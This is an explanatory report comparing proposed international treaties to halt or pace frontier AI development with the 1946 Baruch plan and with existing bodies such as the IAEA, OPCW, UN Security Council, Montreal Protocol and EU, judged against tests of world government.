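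Protective Actions include hacking an AI project to sabotage it, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. Member states would carry out these actions because the coalition would have no forces of its own. A state with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, could act without the Council's permission, even against a country that had never joined the coalition. The state would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, except in an emergency.

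The agreement would also bar the attacker from annexing territory or using the threat as a pretext for regime change, and would require it to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would agree neither to retaliate against a measured attack nor to treat it as aggression. The Council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States could apparently block a finding against an American strike.

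A member could leave on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in danger. Several arms-control treaties use the same wording. The other conditions for leaving are much harsher, and Scher and colleagues say these go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. Before leaving, a country would have to hand over or disable all its registered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The ban would still apply to it after it left, and members could attack its data centres if it tried to build superintelligence.

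Scher and colleagues mention some ways to make leaving even harder, which they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or chips could require regular permission from several governments to keep working.

The agreement has no end date. It might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and the world had a closely monitored project to build it. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first. The articles don't specify who would declare these conditions met. Under the normal voting rule, either leading power could block an end to the halt, although either could also make it collapse by withdrawing.

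These measures could be introduced in stages. Scher and colleagues sketch a route that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by confidential reports on each other's most dangerous systems. The two governments would test the inspections before accepting full limits.

### The treaty published with the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and chips, and almost identical rules on Protective Actions and withdrawal. It differs mainly in who would be in charge.

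The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All members would meet at least once a year to set policy and approve the budget, with one vote each. A 15-seat Executive Council would handle matters between meetings. The five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) would have seats, and the members would elect the other ten, taking geographical balance into account. Nobody would have a veto. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection or approve a lower cap on training, so the United States could lose a vote on whether inspectors should visit an American data centre.

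Inspectors would answer to the agency rather than to Washington and Beijing. The start-up in Lyon would no longer need an American and a Chinese signature. It could go ahead if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. The agency would keep information about the run confidential unless it found a violation.

The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, however, would be much harder to amend than Scher and colleagues' agreement. Any member could block an amendment by voting against it or, if the Council had recommended it, by rejecting it within 90 days. A majority could therefore tighten the treaty's numerical limits but not change its purpose. The treaty would take more power from the United States and China than Scher and colleagues' agreement would, and less from other countries.

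Its limits on research are also broader, covering all work on AI other than machine learning. The other draft would restrict such work only if it moved materially towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect. Staff could track former AI researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

### Calls for a ban or a pause

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has been calling for a treaty since before either draft appeared. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute, tested emergency plans, and protection for whistleblowers. An international agency would enforce the cap, but states would negotiate its design later. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning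 shot.

A ban on superintelligence is harder to apply than a cap on compute, because somebody has to decide when a project is aiming at superintelligence. A company could say that it wanted only a better coding assistant. Scher and colleagues deal with this by presuming that anyone who breaks their proposed agreement's limits on training without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A government that supports a ban in principle may still object to that presumption, or to letting foreign inspectors apply it.

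PauseAI asks for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI but does not specify its form. Elmore suggests that a body like the United Nations could oversee it. She asks, but does not answer, whether the world should also have a central research organisation modelled on the IAEA or on CERN, the European physics laboratory. She lists methods for checking compliance among the things to develop during the pause. She also points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons, and asks how countries without an AI industry would share in AI's benefits.

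Institutions with very different amounts of power could meet this demand. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could satisfy it, but so could a two-country treaty with no permanent staff.

### Pacts between the United States and China

Some proposals would let AI development continue at a slower pace. A July 2026 report by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors recommended that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown," in which each could check on the other. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo wants these companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

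Such a pact would need much less central administration than a global halt. Each government could apply the limits to its own companies while the other verified the results. Neither would need the power to arrest or bomb anyone on the other's territory, since each would punish cheating mainly by resuming the race. That threat might not work if the cheater was already far ahead.

Other groups focus on preparing for an agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and prepare ways to verify limits. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on both. The Center for American Progress, a liberal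 think tank, urged the US and China to discuss pacing at their September 2026 meeting, though it did not expect a treaty to result.

Verification is central to all these proposals because the US and Chinese governments do not trust each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* compares it to nuclear arms control, where technical tools made extraordinary coordination possible between rivals. Such tools provide governments with evidence without giving anyone the authority to act on it.

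### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposes that, as a first step, each leading developer admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work on its premises with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Banks already have a similar arrangement, in which government supervisors sometimes sit among the staff. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei reported in November that they had started work.

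Embedded evaluators could catch things that a chip register would not show. Leicht and Singer describe them as having access to internal models, logs and communications, so they might notice a team quietly ignoring an agreed limit. The evaluators could not find someone else's secret data centre. They would also need a standard to check against, and Leicht and Singer note that companies have not yet agreed whether "pacing" should limit what models can do, how much compute goes into them, or how a company divides its resources between existing models and new ones.

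The second step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under such a law, the power to command companies would belong to an existing government.

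Only the third step is global. The United States and other democracies would seek whatever cooperation they can get from authoritarian governments, while recognizing how hard it would be to check that everyone complied. Amodei's November essay narrows this to American coordination with China on AI safety and does not call for a world agency.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues' agreement would do nearly the opposite. China would join as a leader, and members could normally buy chips from one another, while outsiders could not get them. Amodei's approach would offer China much less in return for cooperating on safety, though China might still agree if its leaders came to fear losing control of AI.

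### Principles, protocols and a citizens' assembly

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a more gradual route in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). In a framework convention, states agree on broad aims first and negotiate the details in later agreements called protocols. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 worked this way, with specific targets for cutting emissions added five years later in the Kyoto Protocol. Such conventions usually have regular conferences and a small secretariat. An AI convention might require almost nothing of its members at first and gain stronger powers later, but only over the states that accepted the relevant protocol.

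Landemore (2026) proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* to give the question to a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies usually bring together people chosen by lot, who hear from experts and then deliberate. Ireland convened one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, but its parliament and voters made the decisions. A global assembly would have no world parliament to report to. Its independence might give its conclusions moral weight, but a company could ignore them unless a government turned them into law.

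The weakest proposal comes from the British government. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It would set no limit on the pace of development, so it would slow AI only if governments followed it with their own rules.

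### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | New body? | Could that body command states or people? | Who would use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Yes, a coalition with an Executive Council and technical staff | Member states, on AI matters; people mainly through national law | Member states |
| Treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes, an International Superintelligence Agency | Member states, on AI matters; people mainly through national law | Member states |
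| Miotti's compute cap | Yes, an enforcement agency | Left to later negotiation | Left to later negotiation |
| PauseAI's treaty, as Elmore describes it | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| US–China verified slowdown, as Axios reported it | None required | No; each government would direct its own companies | Each government within its own territory |
| Amodei's three steps | No world body; outside evaluators inside companies | No; national laws would bind companies | National authorities |
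| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Normally a conference of members and a secretariat | Only as later protocols allowed | Depends on later protocols |
| Landemore's citizens' assembly | Yes, a global assembly | Only if governments gave its decisions legal effect | Governments that adopted its decisions |
| Manchester Compact | None announced | No | Nobody |

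## Was the 1946 plan for atomic energy a plan for world government?

In 1946 the United Nations spent six months debating an American plan for a world authority over atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, helped design the plan and told the public that it would create a world government in that one field. Others in Washington and Moscow described it very differently.

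### Owning the dangerous work

The plan began as a report to the State Department, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson was the official who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal chaired the board of five consultants who wrote it. The consultants write that they first looked for a way to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check compliance, but unanimously gave up on the idea.

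The board's main difficulty was that power stations and bombs need much of the same mining, refining and processing. If each country could do this work for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to notice when a lawful plant was being used unlawfully. By one estimate, a single plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The board doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work, or that inspectors who did no research of their own could keep up with those trying to fool them. It also expected suspicion to lead to cheating, since a country that feared its neighbour was secretly building a bomb would want to start building one too.

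The board therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries and plants that made bomb material. The uranium mines of the Belgian Congo, for example, would have come under international management. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually operate some power stations, mostly under licence. Even so, the board expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants.

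Ownership would make inspection much simpler, because anyone else who mined uranium for any reason would be breaking the rules. Inspectors would only have to find "an operation that should not be going on at all". This depended on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The board admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

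The Authority would have had almost no armed force. It would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The board thought any United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". If the Authority suspected a hidden site, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the country to let inspectors in.

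### Baruch's punishments

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to a history published by the Global Governance Forum, Baruch objected that the Acheson–Lilienthal plan provided only an early warning that a country was rearming. He wanted a way to enforce the rules.

In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The offences would include possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He added that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

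Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, even one against itself. Baruch wanted no veto for countries that broke their promises on atomic energy. He argued there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. He said he was concerned with the veto only in this field. But he hoped countries that had learned to control atomic weapons could go on to control other weapons of mass destruction, and he spoke of eliminating war. He did not say whose forces would carry out the punishments.

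The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Time reported that the speech was warmly received, but that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

### What people called it at the time

Three weeks before Baruch's speech, Oppenheimer wrote in *Atomic Explosives* (1946) that the board's plan proposed "that in the field of atomic energy there be set up a world government". Nations would give up their sovereignty in that field, where international law would apply and no nation would have a legal veto. He thought sovereign states could reach this point only by conquest or by each giving up part of its sovereignty. The plan relied on states giving up sovereignty, and any country could refuse to ratify it. He also hoped that once nations had made such a commitment in one field, they could extend it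 to others.

Oppenheimer was not asking for a world state. According to the Global Governance Forum's history, he never supported scrapping the United Nations Charter. He thought America's history up to the Civil War showed how hard it was to set up a federal authority over societies with very different values, according to *Arms Control*, a chapter in a biography of Einstein.

Acheson evidently did not think the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a world government, since he saw world government as a step beyond it. At a meeting with Baruch's team in May 1946, he said the only two ways to go further than the report were a treaty that bound every nation to go to war against a violator, which he said meant little, and world government, which he said meant nothing at all. He later explained that a government works only if about 95% of the people accept it, and gave the British in Ireland, Palestine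 and India as examples of what happens otherwise.

Einstein wanted a world government. In 1945, Time reported, he said that the secret of the bomb should go to such a government, not to the United Nations. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found it and commit all their military strength to it. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he said that no member should be allowed to secede, and accepted that this risked civil war. The same article described the American plan as a proposal for "supranational control". He was doubtful about anything less than a world government. Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government (1945)* (2017) quotes his warning that nations would give only "lip service" to treaties while they considered atomic weapons vital to their security.

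Many atomic scientists agreed with Einstein on the goal of world government but not on the timing. Einstein, Oppenheimer and other leading physicists contributed to *One World or None*, a 1946 paperback that sold more than 100,000 copies. Wittner writes in *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* that most members of the early atomic scientists' movement saw world government as the best way to survive. But he also quotes a group of Chicago scientists who said that a world government was unlikely to come before the arms race became acutely dangerous, so international controls on atomic energy were urgently needed in the meantime.

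The most committed world federalists would have found the Authority far too weak. According to Inkstick, four scientists at Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched uranium, wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics to ask their views on world government. The four believed that nations had to hand over all their external sovereignty, including the power to declare war and keep armies. According to Common Dreams, the United World Federalists, an American campaign group, had over 50,000 members by the close of the 1940s. The Common Dreams article is sympathetic to the cause and raises the question of whether a world republic could help to control "runaway artificial intelligence" today.

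Soviet officials thought the plan would let the United States get its way. Their delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons instead, and rejected the American plan in July 1946. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an article on a Russian history site, explains that the Authority would have been independent of the Security Council and made decisions by majority vote, and the United States could count on a majority.

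Four Soviet scientists made a similar objection to Einstein's much larger project, a world government. In 1947 he wrote an open letter to the General Assembly, which Global Governance Forum's *Albert Einstein* quotes as calling for a "modification of the traditional concept of national sovereignty". The scientists replied in a Moscow magazine later that year, and an American scientists' committee reprinted their reply with Einstein's response. In *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists*, Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues (1948) argued that world government would be a cover for American capitalists who wanted to dominate the world. They also objected to his suggestion that other countries could start without the Soviet Union. Einstein answered that Soviet distrust of outsiders was understandable, but that his critics condemned anarchy in the economy while defending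 it between states.

Even people who wanted a world government disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, another supporter, wrote to Einstein in 1947 that trying to conciliate Russia was useless, and called the hope of achieving anything that way "wishful thinking".

### The plan and the six tests

The Authority would have needed *universal reach*, because a country that mined its own uranium outside the system could have defeated it. But Oppenheimer wrote that a country could withdraw, and that the Authority would then presumably collapse. Under Baruch's rules, a country that left would presumably have had to give up the Authority's plants on its territory, since seizing them would have been an offence.

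The plan clearly fails the test of *general jurisdiction*, because the Authority would have governed one industry.

The two versions differ on *law made without each state's consent*. The Acheson–Lilienthal board left open which decisions would need approval from individual nations, which from a United Nations body, and which the Authority could make alone. Baruch's version meets this criterion more clearly, because the Soviet Union could have faced a punishment it had voted against.

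The versions also differ on *direct authority over individuals*. The board expected the Authority to license governments rather than deal directly with companies or laboratories. A physicist in Manchester who wanted a research reactor would have applied through the British government. Under Baruch's proposal, the same physicist could have been tried for building an illegal reactor.

Neither version would have had *force that no state can resist*. Punishing the United States or the Soviet Union would have required other countries to fight a major war. Oppenheimer opposed solving this problem by giving an international agency its own atomic bombs. He wrote that they "are not police weapons", since they cannot distinguish the guilty from the innocent, and that any country might be tempted to seize them.

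The test of *final say* is the hardest to apply. The line between dangerous and safe work would have moved as science advanced, and whoever drew it could have enlarged the Authority's monopoly. Baruch expected the Authority itself to draw the line, because it would know the most about the science, so his version of the plan partly passes the test. The Authority would have needed a new agreement to extend its powers beyond atomic energy.

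The board's plan would therefore have created a supranational authority that owned a great deal of property. Baruch's plan came close to a limited world government, because its law could bind unwilling states and perhaps individuals, but it had no armed force to back that law. Clark and Sohn added one in their 1958 proposal. Oppenheimer's label was accurate about sovereignty over uranium, but it could mislead anyone who assumed that a government has an army or a police force.

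### Why the plan failed

The United States wanted a working system of control before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban before serious talks about control. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in six months. The American timetable would have had foreign geologists surveying Soviet territory while the United States still had the world's only atomic bombs. The Soviet timetable would have required the Americans to give up those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

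On 31 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had no chance of being adopted.

The original plan might have failed even without Baruch's attack on the veto. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. An American official's notes in the *Department of State Atomic Energy Files* record that Oppenheimer himself thought the proposed system was "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet one. The Soviet Union was a police state that hid its factories from its own citizens, so it was unlikely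 to let an international staff run its uranium mines.

American support may not have been very firm either. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about newer technologies such as AI. It concludes that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical.

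### Was world government the missing ingredient?

Countries built their own arsenals instead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain, France and China had all followed by 1964. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty its inspectors check the nuclear plants of countries that have promised not to build bombs. The treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, and they promised only to negotiate towards disarmament.

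World federalists can argue that this history proves them right. The board that wrote the 1946 report had seen American atomic secrets, and it concluded that inspecting national plants would never be enough. Governments then rejected its alternative, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Inspections also failed in some of the ways the board had feared. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

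The plan collapsed during negotiations, so nobody found out whether the Authority could have controlled atomic energy without an army. The Soviet Union rejected something weaker than a world government, and would surely have rejected a world government too. The episode is therefore good evidence that a great power may reject strong control, but much weaker evidence that strong control requires a world government.

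The case that weaker control was enough rests on how few countries have built the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine do, although many others could build them. Germany and Japan run or have run large nuclear industries without making a bomb, and Sweden abandoned a weapons programme. No world authority owns the uranium mines, and the inspectors check national plants in much the way the 1946 board thought hopeless.

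The treaty was not the only thing that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. American and Soviet allies had less need for their own bombs because a superpower protected them, and both superpowers put pressure on countries that tried to build bombs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and then tested a bomb. Still, treaties, alliances and pressure have kept the number of nuclear states far below what Kennedy feared. But the United States and Russia still have the arsenals that the 1946 plan was meant to prevent.

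## Do existing international bodies already hold such powers?

Governments turned down the 1946 plan for atomic energy, but they have since accepted a good deal of outside authority over nuclear plants, chemical factories, refrigerants and, in Europe, much of their economic law. Advocates of AI treaties cite this record. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that inspects for chemical weapons. If existing bodies already have the powers that a slowdown institution would need, and they do not amount to a world government, then a slowdown institution probably would not be one either. That argument works only if the powers are alike, which depends on the details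 of the treaties.

### Inspectors in nuclear plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the IAEA's inspections compulsory for every member except the five recognised nuclear powers. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. According to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, it uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Putting cameras and inspectors in data centres would extend this practice to another kind of facility.

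The International Atomic Energy Agency has less power outside the sites a country declares. Since 1997 it has offered governments an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in other places, but a government can decline to sign. The agency can also ask for a special inspection of a suspicious site. If the government refuses, inspectors cannot enter by force, and the agency's board of 35 governments can only report the matter to the UN Security Council.

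Members also keep control over their own obligations. An amendment to the treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, and members have never adopted one. A country may leave on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger, and no one else can overrule that decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal this way in 2003.

The treaty's duration is a partial exception. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it indefinitely for all of them. They did so in 1995 without a vote. A member that disliked the extension would still have been bound by it, though it could have left the treaty.

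### Inspections at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has to give only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country. The host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and an annex to the convention lets it wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before opening the site.

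Other governments can stop the inspection, but only with difficulty. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to reject a request as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Rejection requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their AI agreement on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, whereas the AI agreement's Council would have to approve an inspection before it could start. The suspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. On challenge inspections, the strictest AI draft would therefore require less of the United States and China than both accepted when they ratified the Convention in 1997.

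The United States has since limited its commitment to accept inspections. When Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Members have also been cautious about requesting challenge inspections, and none did so in the convention's first 25 years. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies missed an obvious chance in 2018. A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April, they bombed Syrian sites to which they could have sent inspectors. The article calls the choice of one target questionable.

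The OPCW has limited power to make or enforce rules. If members cannot agree on a technical change, such as adding a chemical to the controlled list, two-thirds of them can impose it on everyone. Larger changes need much wider consent. The OPCW cannot prosecute anyone, so each member must make chemical weapons a crime under its own law. It can suspend a violator's voting rights, as it did Syria's in 2021, and refer serious cases to the United Nations. Members may leave on 90 days' notice.

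### Orders from the Security Council

The Security Council has the broadest legal powers of any global body. Members of the United Nations agree in advance, under its Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council decides whether there is a threat to peace. It can then order every member to cut off trade, transport and communications with the offender, and it can use armed force if those measures would not be enough. The Charter normally forbids the United Nations to intervene in a country's domestic affairs, but it makes an exception for this kind of enforcement. It also requires the organisation to ensure that non-members keep the peace, so a country could not escape the Council's powers by leaving.

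The Council used these powers after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, when it ordered every country to stop nearly all trade with Iraq and then authorised a war to drive the Iraqi army out. In 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, it required every country to make financing terrorism a crime. This was in effect a criminal law for the whole world, but more than 170 countries had no vote on it because only the Council's 15 members voted. If the Council judged that superintelligence threatened peace, it could presumably order a global cap on training without a new treaty.

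However, the Security Council could not do so over the objection of the United States or China. A decision of this kind needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. When the Council only recommends a peaceful settlement, a country involved in the dispute must abstain. The Charter has no such rule for sanctions or force, so permanent members can still veto their own punishment, a power Baruch wanted to remove.

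The Council also lacks an army. The Charter requires members to sign agreements making troops available when the Council calls for them, but no member has ever signed one. In practice, the Council authorizes willing countries to use force.

Some of the Council's decisions apply to individuals. In the 1990s it set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and the Yugoslav tribunal indicted Slobodan Milošević while he was still a head of state. It also keeps lists of people whose money every country must freeze. In 2001 it listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected backer of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's top court struck down the freeze in 2008 because Kadi hadn't been given a fair chance to answer the accusation. The Council can therefore act against individuals through the governments that carry out its decisions, but a court outside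 the UN can block enforcement.

### Majority votes on ozone

The ozone treaty lets its members tighten a limit without waiting for everyone to ratify the change, a power that would be useful for AI. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricts chemicals such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. After a scientific review, members can decide to cut a listed chemical faster. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds every member, normally six months after formal notice.

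Members have used this procedure several times. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought forward the end of CFC production in richer countries from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen changes bound all members from September 1993, less than a year after the meeting. Members have generally agreed on such changes without a vote, but a reluctant government negotiates differently when it knows the others could outvote it.

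The shortcut covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which countries must ratify individually. Under a similar rule for AI, members could vote to lower an existing cap on training, but they could not use the shortcut to start regulating robots.

The Montreal Protocol also bars members from trading controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. A country that has joined but not ratified an amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals that the amendment covers. Non-members are exempt if they can show with data that they are following the rules anyway, so the ban punishes their conduct more than their refusal to sign. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to make the original cuts and created a fund to help them. Every country eventually joined, though any of them can still leave on a year's notice.

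Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on selling chips to non-members works similarly, but it has no comparable exemption for those that behave well.

### European law

The European Union has more legal power over its members than any of the four global regimes has over theirs. Its regulations become law in all 27 countries without national parliaments passing them. On most subjects, 15 governments can adopt a law if they represent 65% of the EU's population, although tax and foreign policy usually need unanimity. Citizens can rely on European law in their national courts, and judges are supposed to apply it even when a national law contradicts it.

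The EU also acts directly on companies. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android phone software, a sum that judges later reduced slightly. The Commission could impose the fine itself, without asking Ireland, where Google has its European headquarters, to do it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can similarly fine companies that build general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. The Act's strictest duties start at 10^25 training calculations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues' ban would begin.

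The EU cannot use force to make a member government obey. In 2015 a majority of governments voted to share out refugees among the member states. Hungary voted against the plan, challenged it in the EU's top court and lost, but still took none of the refugees in its quota. The EU had no police to send. It can fine a disobedient government and withhold its subsidies. These penalties hurt, but a government willing to pay can hold out for a long time.

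The EU also cannot extend its own powers to new policy areas. Its members have to agree unanimously to change its treaties, and some of their courts claim the right to decide when it has exceeded its powers. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow an EU court's judgment about the European Central Bank's bond purchases. Members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020 after years of bitter argument, and the other members did not threaten force to stop it.

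### The six tests applied

The grid below scores these bodies and three AI proposals. "Partly" means a body has the power over some subjects or in some circumstances. Scher and colleagues' agreement is the strictest draft. The US–China pact is a verified slowdown in which each government limits its own companies. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, in the last row, proposes a broad agreement with later protocols, including one on risks to global public safety and security.

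| Body or proposal | Universal reach without exit | General jurisdiction | Law without each state's consent | Direct authority over individuals | Force no state can resist | Final say over its own powers | Name that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | No | No | No | No | No | International governance |
| OPCW | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | International governance |
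| UN Security Council | Partly | No | Over all but five states | Partly | Partly | Partly | Supranational authority |
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | International governance |
| European Union | No | Partly | Yes, on most subjects | Yes | No | Partly | Supranational authority |
| Strictest AI draft | Yes, on paper | No | Over all but two states | Partly | Partly | Over all but two states | Supranational authority, close to limited world government |
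| US–China pact | No | No | No | No | No | No | International governance |
| Framework convention on AI | No | No | No | No | No | No | International governance |

Some of these scores are close calls. The Montreal Protocol has a little supranational authority, since a country can be outvoted and still have to cut controlled chemicals faster, but most of what it does depends on each country's consent. The Security Council gets no credit for general jurisdiction because it must at least claim to be protecting peace. It has interpreted this very broadly, though, and in 2014 declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace.

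The strictest draft AI agreement is the hardest to classify. It passes the first test on paper, because its ban would apply even to countries that never joined or that left, but in practice nobody could make the United States give up its data centres. The draft would partly reach individuals, because foreign officials could interview researchers and refuse permission for a company's training run, but national courts would impose the punishments.

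How much the draft looks like a government depends on the country. Kenya would have to follow rules it had no vote on, accept amendments it opposed and expect an attack if it built a forbidden data centre, which would be very close to living under a limited world government. For the United States, the draft would be a treaty with China in which either side can veto almost anything. Clark and Sohn's 1958 plan was more clearly a limited world government, because it would have abolished the great powers' vetoes and disarmed them along with everyone else.

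### Which powers would be new?

A US–China pact would need almost no new powers. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other for decades with no authority above them. Under the 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, each could keep inspectors at the gates of a former missile factory in the other country for up to 13 years, weighing the lorries that came out and sometimes x-raying them. An AI pact would send inspectors into commercial buildings instead of military ones, but OPCW inspectors already visit private chemical plants. The new element would be chips that either government could switch off remotely, since none of the existing bodies can do that to a member's machines.

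A framework convention would need no new powers at all, at least until its members agreed on protocols.

Most of the powers in the strictest draft also have precedents. Its on-site monitoring comes from the IAEA, its short-notice inspections from the OPCW and its trade bans from the ozone treaty, and its two leaders' vetoes resemble those in the Security Council. But at least four of its powers go beyond anything the existing bodies have.

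Britain kept its factories when it left the European Union, but a country that left the AI agreement would lose its chips and still be subject to the ban.

*Permission to attack.* The United Nations Charter bars states from using force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues treat a strike on a superintelligence project as self-defence, even if nobody has attacked yet. Countries have bombed suspected weapons sites on similar reasoning, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025. But the AI draft would have members accept such strikes in advance, and none of the five existing bodies requires that.

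The Security Council can give orders under the UN Charter but cannot amend it. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Council. The AI draft, by contrast, would let the United States and China make amendments by themselves.

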